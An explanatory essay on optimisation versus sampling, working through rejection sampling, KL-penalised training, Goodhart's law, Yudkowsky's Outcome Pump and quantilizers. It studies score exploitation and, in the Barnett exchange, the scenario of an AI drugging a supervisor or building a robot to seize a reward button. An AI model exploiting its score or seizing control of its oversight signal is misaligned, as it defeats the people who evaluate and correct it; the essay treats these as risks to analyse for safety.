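# Optimisation versus sampling: when a powerful search counts as goal-directed

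## Sampling, conditioning and maximising

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, optimisation commonly means finding outcomes that do well by some measure. Sampling means drawing outcomes at random, each with its own probability. Some processes fit both descriptions, which makes it unclear whether they pursue a goal or only pick from what was likely to happen anyway. This matters for AI safety because many worries about powerful systems concern systems that pursue goals.

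The simplest process of this sort is a machine that draws an outcome at random and tests it. If the outcome fails, the machine discards it and draws again. The first outcome that passes is the output. One can describe this as a search, because the machine keeps drawing until it hits a target. One can equally describe it as sampling, because the output is a random member of the set of outcomes that pass, with likelier outcomes turning up more often. Both descriptions predict the same outputs.

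Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, base a theory of decision-making under limited resources on a search of this kind. They call the two styles of description "dynamic" and "teleological". A dynamic description lists what an agent does in each contingency, while a teleological one names a quantity that the agent's behaviour maximises. They think the teleological style explains more, because it also supplies a preference that accounts for why the agent behaves this way and not another. But they concede in a footnote that one can construct such a quantity for any behaviour. The existence of such a quantity is therefore not evidence that an agent has a goal.

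### Conditioning a loaded die

Suppose the machine throws a loaded die whose faces, from one to six, come up with probabilities 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.02. These probabilities, before any selection, are called the base distribution, or prior. A throw passes the test if it shows a five or a six. One throw in ten passes, so the machine needs ten throws on average. Its output is a five 80% of the time and a six 20% of the time, because fives are four times as likely as sixes in the prior and the test doesn't change that ratio.

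Keeping only the outcomes that meet a test, and rescaling their probabilities so that they sum to one, is conditioning. Redrawing until a draw passes is rejection sampling, and it is one way to carry conditioning out. The test may also be a matter of chance. Write P(x) for the base probability of an outcome x and a(x) for the chance that the machine accepts x once it has drawn it. Then

new probability of x = P(x)·a(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of P(y)·a(y) over all outcomes y.

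On each throw, the chance of drawing x and keeping it is P(x)·a(x). A rejected throw puts the machine back where it started, so the output probabilities depend only on the ratios between these products. Dividing each product by Z, the chance that a single throw is kept, gives those probabilities. If the machine keeps every six but only half of the fives, the products are 0.02 for a six and 0.04 for a five, and the output is a six one time in three.

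Hoover (2022) points out in *rejection sampling expo* that "rejection sampling" can mean either the textbook algorithm, which draws from an easy distribution to imitate a harder one, or plain guess-and-check, which draws until some condition holds. The formula covers both, since guess-and-check is the case in which a(x) is always 0 or 1.

The procedure does not require anyone to want the outcome. *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum, 2012) models everyday inference with QUERY, an abstract machine that conditions one random process on another by simulation. If the condition is that the grass is wet, the accepted draws are likely explanations of wet grass, and few people would call that steering towards wet grass. The same arithmetic looks much more like pursuing a wish when the condition is "the user is rich" and the draws are real courses of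 events, as in the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time.

### How much selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a unit for the strength of selection in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take the outcome that occurred, add up the base probability of every outcome at least as good, and take the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. For a machine with a pass-or-fail test this gives

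bits of selection = −log₂ P(accepted set),

so that each bit halves the set of outcomes that remain. The test for a five or a six applies −log₂ 0.10, or about 3.3 bits. A test that only a six can pass applies −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.6 bits.

Ortega and colleagues derive the same logarithm differently, from three conditions on a measure of search effort. The measure must depend only on the probability of the target, rise as that probability falls, and add up when one narrows the target in stages. Only a multiple of the negative logarithm of the probability meets all three. In their model the expected number of draws is one over the probability of the target, so a three-bit search takes eight draws on average and a twenty-bit search takes about a million.

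That link between bits and effort holds for blind redrawing but not for search in general. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that his measure omits the number of trials. The objection is fair as far as it goes, because a clever search may find a one-in-a-million outcome in a few steps. Bits measure how rare a result is, and a single result may be rare by luck, so only a run of rare results is good evidence of selection. For example, an honest throw of the loaded die shows a six one time in fifty, and that six scores 5.6 bits although no one selected it.

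The count also depends heavily on the base distribution. Against a fair die, a six counts as 2.6 bits instead of 5.6, so a figure in bits is almost meaningless unless the base distribution is stated. Yudkowsky notes that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, because their own minds have already made those solutions probable, even where a chimpanzee would hardly ever find them. The later essay *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the dependence explicit by including a "default distribution", which may represent someone's beliefs about what happens if nobody acts, or the results of some default action.

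A test that accepts by chance has no sharp accepted set, and for such cases the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the distance that selection has moved the whole distribution. For a new distribution Q and a base distribution P it is

KL(Q‖P) = the sum over x of Q(x)·log₂[Q(x)/P(x)].

For the die conditioned on a five or a six, this comes to 0.8·log₂(0.8/0.08) + 0.2·log₂(0.2/0.02). Both ratios are 10, so the answer is log₂ 10, the same 3.3 bits as before. The two results agree because conditioning multiplies the probability of every accepted outcome by the same factor.

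Conditioning is also the smallest change to the base distribution that meets the test. *Near log-convexity of measured heat in (discrete) time and consequences* (2018) restates a lemma of Kullback and Leibler that any distribution lying wholly inside a set has a divergence of at least −log P(set) from the base, and conditioning attains this minimum. The machine that keeps only half of its fives also outputs only fives and sixes, but its divergence is 3.39 bits, above the minimum of 3.32. This minimality is the best formal reason for thinking of a machine that conditions as a sampler.

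### From sampling to maximising

A maximiser seems to be a different sort of thing. It returns the outcome with the highest score, however improbable that outcome was. Yet one formula covers it and the sampler together. Let U(x) be the score of x, and give each outcome a weight of

P(x)·exp(βU(x)),

then divide by the total so that the weights sum to one. The number β sets how much the score counts. Each extra point of score multiplies an outcome's weight by e^β, which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 148 when β is 5. For the loaded die, with the number on the face as the score, the results are these.

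| β | One to four | Five | Six | KL from base (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0 |
| 1 | 42.7% | 34.1% | 23.2% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 31.7% | 58.5% | 3.33 |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 2.6% | 97.3% | 5.41 |
| without limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.64 |

At β = 0 the result is the base distribution, and as β grows the probability of the top-scoring outcome approaches 1. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) interprets this range as running from an agent that cannot process information and falls back on its prior habits to a perfectly rational agent. Negative values of β favour low scores, and *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) treats them as representing choices made against the agent's interest.

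A redrawing machine can produce every row of the table. Ortega and colleagues show that it only has to accept x with probability exp(β[U(x) − U*]), where U* is the highest score available. At a very large β, the machine accepts only a six, which takes about fifty throws to get. If U* is set too low, the machine gives the wrong distribution, so somebody must know in advance how good the best outcome could be. A maximiser without that knowledge has to look at every candidate, because a candidate can be judged good enough on its own but has to be compared with all the others to be judged the best.

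An outcome with a base probability of zero stays at zero for every β, so even the extreme end of the scale can only produce outcomes that were already possible. If the score has only two values, pass and fail, raising β without limit is the same as conditioning on a pass, and the passing outcomes keep their relative probabilities. A large β therefore makes a maximiser extreme only if the score is fine enough to single out one outcome.

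The distribution with these weights is also the solution to a problem about trade-offs. Among all distributions Q, it is the one that maximises

expected score under Q − (1/β)·KL(Q‖P),

with natural logarithms in the KL term. The proof takes a line: the expression equals a constant minus 1/β times the divergence of Q from the weighted distribution, and a divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are the same. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, apply this to language models, programs that assign probabilities to strings of text. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one here.) A common way of training such models is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn a higher reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Without the penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability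 on the single highest-reward string. With it, the optimum is the original distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward, which has the form of a Bayesian update on evidence. The identity remains in use: *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it again for whole sequences of an agent's behaviour.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that inference is the better description. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without the divergence term, while methods that minimise a divergence work well without any reinforcement learning, so the divergence must explain why the training succeeds. This is a good argument about why a training recipe succeeds, but a weaker argument that the trained model has no goals, since the mathematics gives the same distribution under either description. Ortega and colleagues, working from essentially the same formula, preferred the language of purposes.

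Yudkowsky's essay suggests a rule of thumb: describing a process as optimisation is useful when we can predict where it will end up but not how it will get there, and when no simpler description works as well. If a coin always lands heads, for example, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. The redrawing machine meets the first condition, because we can predict that its last throw will show a five or a six but not what the rejected throws will be. It fails the second, because "it throws until it gets a five or a six" is a complete and simpler description.

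### Bad scores and real opponents

When a score differs from what its user wants, strong selection does harm that is easy to mistake for malice. Suppose the user wants a high face, but the machine selects throws by a camera's reading of the die. Once in 10,000 throws, the die lands leaning against the rim and the camera reads it as a seven. If the machine accepts readings of five or more, about one output in a thousand is a leaning die. If it accepts only six or more, about one in 200 is. If it returns the highest reading possible, every output is a leaning die, even though nobody has tampered with anything.

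This is score exploitation, in which selection is strong enough to find the outcomes where the score is wrong. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model selection as a threshold on the score, which is again conditioning, and distinguish several ways in which the score and the goal can diverge. A threshold alone is enough to produce the form they call extremal. Selection pushes outcomes into a region where the usual relationship between score and goal fails, either because the score was a simplification that worked well enough in the ordinary range, or because the relationship itself changes at the extremes. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built to withstand.

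A milder problem arises even without any such region. If the score is the goal plus random error, high-scoring outputs will tend to have errors in their favour, so their scores will overstate their worth. The severity depends on how often large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), find only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, so a higher score there tends to mean a worse outcome. This model also has no opponent. Moderate selection gives some protection, because typical outputs avoid the extremal problem and optimising too hard moves away from them, as Demski and Garrabrant observe in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

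The adversarial form in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme requires another agent with goals of its own. In their simplest model, the user's score is the user's goal plus some irrelevant feature X. The agent learns this and arranges for high values of X to coincide with what it wants. When the user selects for high scores, the user also selects for X and so serves the agent. Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss bounties, citing the perhaps legendary case of colonial officials who paid for dead cobras and so gave people a reason to breed them.

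An adversary may work through extremal effects, so the final output can look the same with or without one. The difference is in the base distribution. If the only problem is a faulty camera, one throw in 10,000 leans against the rim, whatever test the machine applies. If a bystander profits from false sevens and knows about the camera, he can prop the dice up, and leaning dice become common even before selection. A complete log of the throws, including rejected ones, would reveal his interference unless he had been at the table from the beginning.

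*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* lists the complaint that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. It also recalls a more tentative worry, which no longer much troubles its author, that the scheme mixes two kinds of definition, because it defines the extremal form in terms of statistics and the adversarial form in terms of agents. The scheme does mix them, but this is useful here because it separates claims about where the score fails from claims about who, if anyone, is exploiting the failure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton relied on that separation when they studied the effects of selecting too hard on a learned score in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They left out adversarial effects because they judged their models too weak to manipulate the score on purpose, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

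For any process that selects, we can ask how strong the selection is, what base distribution it selects from, and in what sense, if any, the process is goal-directed. The machine that waits for a five or a six applies 3.3 bits of selection to the long-run frequencies of a loaded die. We can't tell from these figures whether the machine is goal-directed, because that depends on what we take the term to require.

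## The Outcome Pump: resetting time until a wish comes true

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine. The user specifies an outcome, and the machine resets time unless that outcome occurs. If the user connects the pump's sensors to a coin, specifies heads and flips the coin, it will land heads. Nobody lives through the failed attempts, because in the story's physics a future that contains a reset is inconsistent and so never happens. The pump isn't sentient and can't break the laws of physics. It selects among whole courses of events in the same way that the machine with the loaded die selects among throws.

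The user can also give each outcome its own reset probability, through what Yudkowsky calls the "future function". If the pump resets 99% of heads and 1% of tails, the even odds of a fair coin become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The KL divergence from the fair coin is 0.92 bits, compared with one bit for a guaranteed tail.

Yudkowsky's next example is a mysterious machine that pays out money. A payout of $10 gets a reset probability of 99.999999% and a payout of $100 gets 99.99999%, so the pump is ten times as likely to accept the larger sum. These acceptance rates are so small that the user needn't know the largest sum the machine can pay, since a rate proportional to the sum doesn't reach 100% until a billion dollars. Yudkowsky expects the payout to be about as high as possible, but with these figures it may not be. If the machine pays $10 a thousand times as often as it pays $100, the pump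 still delivers $10 a hundred times as often. A future function produces extreme outcomes only if it rises faster than their probability falls, and much of the later argument about the pump depends on this condition.

If the user asks the pump for something too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before it happens. Suppose each run has a one-in-a-billion chance of a breakdown. A wish with a prior probability of one in a million is then a thousand times more likely to happen than a breakdown, but a wish with a prior of one in a trillion is a thousand times less likely. The pump's reliability therefore limits the selection it can apply, in this case to about 30 bits.

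### The burning building

The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, can't go in after her. The pump doesn't take requests in English, but it has 3D scanners and some pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photo of the mother's head and shoulders, has the software select the rest of her body, and defines the future function by her distance from the centre of the building. The further away she gets, the less likely a reset becomes.

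The user looks around for a fire engine or a strong runner. Instead, the gas main explodes and hurls the mother's shattered body away from where the building used to be. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and in any future where someone presses it, the probability of a reset is nearly 1. As the user starts to reach for the button, a flaming beam falls out of the sky and crushes them.

According to Yudkowsky, the user asked for distance but wanted the mother to survive. Forbidding explosions doesn't help much, because in his next version she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could forbid that too, but each new rule writes down only one of a great many judgements in advance. The user also wants her to be healthy and not traumatised by the rescue. The user would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would rather avoid it, and might not know whether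 to accept the death of a convicted murderer or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue.

People overlook this because they never consider plans they would rate as terrible. Yudkowsky finds the same blind spot in early biologists who expected group selection to make animals restrain their breeding. In the laboratory, it produced cannibals. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He sorts genies into those one can safely ask to do what one should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. He puts the pump in the second group.

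### How steep the wish has to be

Yudkowsky gives no probabilities for the fire, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose firefighters carry the mother 50 metres out with a prior of 10⁻², an explosion throws her 200 metres with a prior of 10⁻⁶, and otherwise she stays inside, at a distance of zero. For now, these priors are the user's own reasonable estimates.

If the test is only that she ends up outside, the pump accepts both the rescue and the explosion without changing their relative probabilities. Rescue is 10,000 times as likely as the explosion, so the result is almost always an ordinary rescue. The accepted futures have a total prior probability of about one in a hundred, so the pump applies about 6.6 bits of selection.

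Now let acceptance grow with distance d as exp(kd), scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The odds of explosion to rescue are then

10⁻⁶·exp(200k) / 10⁻²·exp(50k) = 10⁻⁴·exp(150k).

They become even when 150k = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21, so k is about 0.061 per metre. At that value of k, an extra 11 metres or so doubles the chance of acceptance.

| k per metre | Still inside | Rescued | Blown out | Blown out, if the pump also rejects "inside" |
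|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 0.03 | 95.6% | 4.3% | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 10.7% | 1.9% | 15.3% |
| 0.061 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| 0.08 | 9.5% | 5.2% | 85.3% | 94.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The three middle columns describe a function like the one in the story, which scores only distance. On these numbers, no value of k makes rescue the most likely result. Its probability peaks at about 15%, because a function steep enough to get her out of the building is also steep enough to make the explosion more likely than rescue. The last column adds the requirement that she be outside, and any k below 0.061 then favours rescue by the firefighters. The user's mistake was therefore to ask for as much distance as possible when a threshold would have been enough, which is a more specific error than leaving out most of human morality.

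Thomas, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, makes a general version of this objection. He thinks the essay is wrong because Yudkowsky wrote it before quantilizers were known. Quantilizers draw at random from the top fraction of a base distribution. People leave burning buildings with firefighters far more often than explosions throw them out, so the pump will blow up the building only if the function strongly favours that. Thomas compares two functions. The first keeps every future in which the mother is more than 100 metres away after five seconds, and only one in a million of the rest. Nobody can carry a person 100 metres in five seconds, so this function favours violent routes. The second keeps every future in which she is that far away after twenty minutes, and one in a thousand of the rest. It can multiply the odds of its target by at most a thousand (about 10 bits), and Thomas expects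 it would probably save her.

A simple bound underlies his argument. If the accepted futures have a total prior probability of p, conditioning on them can multiply the probability of any event by at most 1/p. For the test "outside", p is about one in a hundred, so a one-in-a-million explosion can't become likelier than one in 10,000. The bound also covers freak accidents that nobody thought to forbid. Another commenter imagines a military plane crashing nearby and its nuclear weapon going off, which would move the mother away from the building. The pump could make this very unlikely event at most a hundred times as likely as it was.

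The bound does not protect against harms that were already likely. Suppose the mother has a 99% chance of dying in the fire, and that crews always bring out the bodies by the next day. Every future then passes the test "outside by tomorrow", so the pump applies zero bits of selection and her chance of death stays at 99%. Thomas concludes that only wishes with a very low prior are unsafe. This is right if "unsafe" means that the pump adds to the danger, but the mother can still die after a wish that is safe in this sense.

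Extra conditions deal with this more easily than Yudkowsky's account of patching suggests. One commenter proposes requiring that the mother be safe, whole, uninjured, mentally sound and moving slowly, and expects a few such conditions to make proper rescues much likelier than bad outcomes. This is plausible with a threshold, since each condition removes bad futures and leaves the ordinary rescues in place. It isn't plausible with a steep function, because removing the most extreme outcome leaves the next most extreme one, such as the fall from the window, at the top.

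For very rare wishes the bound allows almost anything, including some behaviour that looks like planning. Yudkowsky remarks in the comments that a powerful enough pump can bring more powerful pumps into existence, which can do the same in turn. If the pump breaks down once in a billion runs and the wish has a prior of 10⁻¹⁵, the pump will almost certainly break before the wish comes true. But suppose there is also a 10⁻⁸ chance that somebody builds a far more reliable pump and uses it to grant the same wish. That outcome is ten times as likely as a breakdown and ten million times as likely as the wish coming true directly, so the usual result is a better pump. We would expect an agent with a goal to acquire a more powerful tool, but here redrawing alone produces that result.

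### The Regret Button as a condition

In terms of conditioning, the Regret Button adds the test "nobody presses the button", which differs from "the user has no regrets". Users may not press it because they are content, but also because they are dead, unconscious or too slow. An outcome in which the user dies can therefore pass the test, which makes the pump seem to defeat the safeguard by killing the user.

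Suppose that the user manages to press the button after 999 in 1,000 bad outcomes, that something prevents it after the other one, and that every press is certain to reset time. The button then cuts the weight of every bad outcome by a factor of a thousand. With a distance function, this raises the value of k at which explosion becomes more likely than rescue from 0.061 to about 0.107, so the button helps a good deal. But in every explosion that isn't reset, something has stopped the user from pressing the button. Without resets, that would happen after only one explosion in a thousand, and to the person under the beam it would look like an assassination.

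The pump isn't acting maliciously, because it has no model of the user and takes no steps to make a beam fall. Falling beams are exactly as common among the futures it draws as they would be without the button. But unlike the machine with the die, the pump leaves no rejected draws to inspect, so someone who uses it once and survives can't tell conditioning from malice by what happens.

With the same numbers, the button works surprisingly well without any distance function. If the mother burns to death, the user will press the button if they can. The accepted futures are then rescues, with a weight of 0.01, and fatal fires in which something also stopped the user from pressing it, with a weight of about 0.001, so the mother survives roughly ten times in eleven.

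One of Yudkowsky's commenters proposes an improved version of this. The pump would have no other functions and would treat the button as pressed by default, until a satisfied user switches it off with a long password. Killing the user with a beam would no longer prevent a reset, because a dead user can't type the password. The commenter admits that the user's brain might spontaneously rewire itself to hate the mother, but thinks this is much less likely than a proper rescue. Another commenter's similar proposal includes a random source that occasionally ends the process, to limit how improbable an event the device can cause. That commenter also mentions the risk that somebody with a gun might demand the password.

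Those risks grow with the strength of selection. Suppose strokes, threats and deceptions together give a prior probability of 10⁻⁷ that someone enters the password without really being satisfied. For a rescue with a prior of 10⁻², one accepted outcome in 100,000 is then a failure. For a wish with a prior of 10⁻¹⁰, false passwords outnumber true ones by a thousand to one. The password is a very good score, but when selection is strong enough it stops being a reliable sign that the user got what they wanted.

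### What the pump samples from

This arithmetic used the user's estimates as the base distribution. Nothing in the story indicates that the pump uses them, and the longest technical dispute in the comments is about what it would use instead.

Yudkowsky opens with a wish from the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to write wishes so carefully that a malicious genie couldn't twist them. One commenter misread the whole essay as being about something actively trying to subvert the user. Richard, another commenter, answered that the pump's definition rules this out, because it only reruns events until the specified outcome occurs, which is a way of sampling from some prior. He reads Yudkowsky as claiming that this is equivalent to a malicious genie, and points out that this can be false, depending on the details of the function. Thomas added that if future AI systems are unsafe, it will be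 because they apply too much optimisation.

The first commenter conceded that the essay does specify how the pump works, but denied that this makes it safe. He argued that the pump would draw from the distribution of physics, perhaps the quantum wave function, which needn't resemble what any person expects. His best approximation was that particles would move the minimum distance needed to produce the outcome. That would favour explosions, since a slight local rise in temperature could start a chain reaction, while an early fire engine would require many things to have gone differently. The reply was that minimum movement would more probably corrupt the pump's sensors, or nudge the brains of the firefighters or the mother, where small changes have large effects.

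The pump conditions on the wish coming true, which leaves the accepted futures in their original proportions. Both sides were guessing about a different rule, one that minimises the movement of particles. That rule picks the future closest to some reference state, however rare that future is. It therefore maximises closeness, and would probably produce peculiar results.

The reply added that if a machine draws from a bizarre distribution and produces bizarre outcomes, the wish isn't really at fault, because the user has built a "weirdly-sampling machine". The first commenter accepted the description and answered that physics is itself a bizarre and inhuman distribution. I think the reply assigns the blame correctly but doesn't help the user much. Anyone who makes a wish has to make it to a particular machine, and a test that is safe with one base distribution can be lethal with another.

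In a deterministic world, the exact state of the world fixes everything that follows, so if the pump restores that state exactly, every rerun will be identical. The wish comes true the first time or never, and the pump has nothing to sample. Outcomes can vary only if the reset is slightly inexact. Small differences in the air or in the user's hand could then change how a coin lands, and the base distribution would be the distribution of those small errors, as magnified by later events.

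Another reading is that a future with a reset literally never happens, so the pump selects among whole histories, including their pasts. One commenter infers that the moment of asking doesn't matter, since the firefighters may have set out five minutes earlier after seeing smoke on the skyline. The same commenter adds that perhaps nobody would ever discover the pump, because histories without it need no improbable events. Sampling histories in a deterministic world again requires a base distribution over starting conditions. Deterministic laws fix what follows from a starting condition but not how probable that condition was, so the distribution has to come from somewhere else.

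In a quantum world, reruns from exactly the same state can differ, and physics supplies the probabilities, but these may be very far from the user's. Suppose the user gives rescue a 1% chance because they are unsure whether a fire crew has already turned into the street. If it has, rescue is practically certain. If it hasn't, the chance that quantum events produce a crew in time is, say, 10⁻³⁰. The user's 1% averages over the two cases, but the pump reruns the one world that exists, and 99 times in 100 that world has no crew. If the gas main there has a 10⁻¹² chance of exploding, an explosion is 10¹⁸ times as likely as a rescue. The pump will therefore almost always satisfy the test "outside", which had a prior of 1%, with an explosion.

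The pump may break down before it produces the explosion. With a breakdown rate of one in a billion, it fails a thousand times for every explosion, and the mother dies in the fire as she would have without it. The pump is likely to cause a catastrophe only if it is less likely to break down than the catastrophe is to happen by chance. Its sensors must be similarly reliable. One commenter describes a version without time travel, in which a device destroys the world in every quantum branch where the wish fails, so that its users experience only success. According to the commenter, this version becomes unreliable once the wish is about as improbable as a faulty sensor reading.

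Thomas accepted that one can't use one's own estimates on the quantum reading. He thought his objection still held unless physics had already more or less settled that the mother would die or that the building contained hazardous materials. He also said he was unsure how much quantum randomness can change in five minutes. The fire crew example suggests that his exception could cover most emergencies, because there is little need for a pump when help is already certain.

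Another commenter argues that the quantum reading doesn't fit the essay. Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful enough pump might have aliens turn up by coincidence. To arrive on time, they must have set out long before anyone made the wish, so rerunning quantum events from the moment of the wish couldn't produce them. The pump can't be using the user's own expectations either, since it never occurred to the user that the gas main might explode. The commenter concludes that the pump is magic and samples from what the user's prior "should be", given the user's observations. I think this reading fits best. It is also less magical than it sounds, because it amounts to spreading probability sensibly over all the starting conditions that match what the user has seen. This supplies the spread of probability that a deterministic world lacked.

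On that reading Thomas is mostly right. "No wish is safe" is too strong, since a threshold with a fair prior, plus a few conditions, will usually get the mother out alive. The claim holds for steep functions and for very rare wishes. On the quantum reading it holds much more widely, because a wish that seems modest to the user may actually be astronomically rare, and only the machine's failure rate could stop the pump from producing it. Richard's point holds on both readings. The pump is a powerful optimiser when it applies 20 bits or more, and it exploits errors in its score, but it is never an adversary.

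### Whether the wish has to contain the values

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, saying that people had been presenting it as proof that he and MIRI, his research institute, once thought it would be very hard to get a superintelligent machine to understand or predict human values. He replied that the example is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, not about an AI. That complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that would reproduce all the judgements a person would make. It matters for what one has to get a superintelligence to want, as opposed to what it can know.

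A commenter called cubefox thought that the essay had aged badly because language models now carry out instructions more or less as people intend them. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of information that has to enter the system's preferences might be "13,333 bits or whatever", and that any number between a hundred and a billion would make the same point. He added that the essay doesn't rule out supplying this information by something as easy as having people type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

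These bits measure the length of a test's description, while bits of selection measure how rarely a future passes the test. "Outside" is a very short test, but only one future in a hundred passes it. A thousand pages of trivia that hold in almost every future would make a very long test that rules out almost no futures. So the calculation about the fire can't refute the claim about complexity, and a wish isn't dangerous merely because its wording is short.

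Matthew Barnett, who had criticised some of these ideas the year before, replied to the note. He said he had never accused MIRI of thinking that an AI would fail to understand human values. His argument was about a function that takes a state of the world and outputs how good it is, in a form that people can inspect and rely on. With such a function, he argued, people would only have to get an AI to care about the function, which is simple to point to, rather than about something as complicated as human values. Barnett thought that language models had made real progress towards building one.

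Yudkowsky answered that a perfect evaluator might simplify some approaches, but that nobody knows how to point an AI at anything, and the target would be as complex as before. He also said that a function can't be connected directly to an AI, because something physical has to embody it. If that is a person pressing a button, the AI may do just as well by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button. Barnett replied that checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one, and that he expected supervisors to stay in control. Neither persuaded the other on that, but Barnett said he had never contested the essay's own claim, which Yudkowsky restated as saying that "crisp physical predicates" don't express what people want.

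The pump is a useful test of the disagreement because it has no pointing problem. It selects for whatever the user enters as the future function. With Barnett's evaluator installed, a wish for a rescue would very probably go well if good futures were reasonably common in the base distribution. If the wished-for outcome were very rare, the pump would select futures in which the evaluator, or the sensors that feed it, had gone wrong, as also happens with the password. Barnett is right that a good evaluator removes most of the difficulty at moderate levels of selection, but Yudkowsky's worry about the button applies at high levels.

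Another commenter objects to the essay's use of "complexity". Algorithmic complexity depends on the programming language, and choosing a language amounts to choosing a prior in which things with short programs count as probable. The commenter complains that the essay relies on the prior of an English-speaking evil genie without justifying it, and that nobody would take this seriously as a guide to how advanced AI behaves. The comparison is unfair because the Outcome Pump doesn't take English, but the general point is correct. A figure such as 13,333 is meaningless until someone specifies the language. In a language that already contains a good model of human judgement, "what this person would approve of" is a short phrase.

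Another comment uses a dialogue about growing meat from bovine stem cells to show that the choice of language for measuring complexity should depend on the process one is trying to influence. Alice needs cells with some 500 particular genetic variants and has no way of steering the cells towards them. Bob tells her that her target has become simple, because a recent paper gives a formula for scoring genomes and she can point to it. Alice agrees that a random computer program is now more likely to print the right genome, but she is growing cells, and they are no more likely to have the variants than before.

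For the pump, that process is the future function. If the user can build it only from distances and scanned shapes, "alive, well and glad to be out" takes a very long program, and Yudkowsky's claim holds. If the pump has a keypad, the program is short: reset unless someone enters the password. The user applies their whole morality when deciding whether to enter it, so the wish doesn't have to contain that morality. Even the bare test "outside" succeeds when selection is mild, for a similar reason. Most of the ways people leave burning buildings involve firefighters, who want them alive, so the base distribution reflects the values that the test omits. This helps less as the future function gets steeper, because the pump can then select outcomes that reflect none of those values, such as a gas main explosion that throws the person outside.

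## Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

Much of the dispute about the Outcome Pump concerned a base distribution that nobody could inspect. A language model's users can sample from its base distribution directly. They can draw as many responses to a prompt as their compute allows, score them, and decide how strongly to select for high scores.

Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling each use a single number to set how strongly to select for a high score. A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by score. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In both methods, the number also limits how much harm the selection can add, including harm that the score doesn't measure.

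### The quantilizer's bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, introduced quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's summary of the paper, *New paper* (2015), suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The quantilizer would then be a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

A quantilizer ranks the outcomes by score and keeps them from the top down until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last outcome only partly fits, it gets whatever share is left. The quantilizer discards the rest and divides the remaining probabilities by q. For the loaded die with q = 0.1, this keeps the fives and sixes, which is equivalent to rerolling until one of them appears. With q = 0.05, it keeps all of the sixes (0.02) but only part of the fives (0.03), so the output is a six 40% of the time. At q = 1 the quantilizer samples from the base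 distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the outcomes the base distribution allows.

The bound follows from the division by q. No outcome can end up with a probability Q(x) greater than P(x)/q. Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Then

expected cost under Q = Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ Σ [P(x)/q]·c(x) = (1/q) × expected cost under P.

The limit on the expected value of c holds even if nobody knows what c is. If c is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for everything else, its expected value is the probability of a catastrophe. With q = 0.01 and a base rate of one in a million, that probability is at most one in 10,000, the same limit as for the explosion when the Outcome Pump only had to get the mother outside. It reaches that limit only if every catastrophe ranks in the top 1%. A maximiser has no such limit, because it produces a catastrophe every time if one has the highest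 score.

Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If a rule gives some outcome x a probability above P(x)/q, the expected cost can rise by more than a factor of 1/q when the cost falls entirely on x, which breaks the guarantee. Each outcome's probability can therefore be at most P(x)/q. A quantilizer maximises the expected score within this limit by giving outcomes their maximum probability in order from the top of the ranking, until the total reaches 1.

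This gives quantilizers an advantage over agents told only to settle for a good enough result. A common objection to that instruction is that an agent might follow it by building a maximiser, which would certainly reach the required standard. MIRI replies that a quantilizer avoids this if building maximisers is a bizarre thing to do under the base distribution. For example, if the base distribution gives building a maximiser a one-in-a-million chance, the bound limits the chance that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so to at most one in 10,000.

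### What the bound needs

As with the Outcome Pump, the bound protects only if the base rate of harm is well below q. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one answer out of 50, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may give it every time, provided the dangerous answers score well.

Someone must also establish that the base distribution is safe. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million draws is catastrophic, a tester needs about three million draws with no catastrophes, and must be able to recognise a catastrophe. This is demanding, but the tester can do it before choosing a score.

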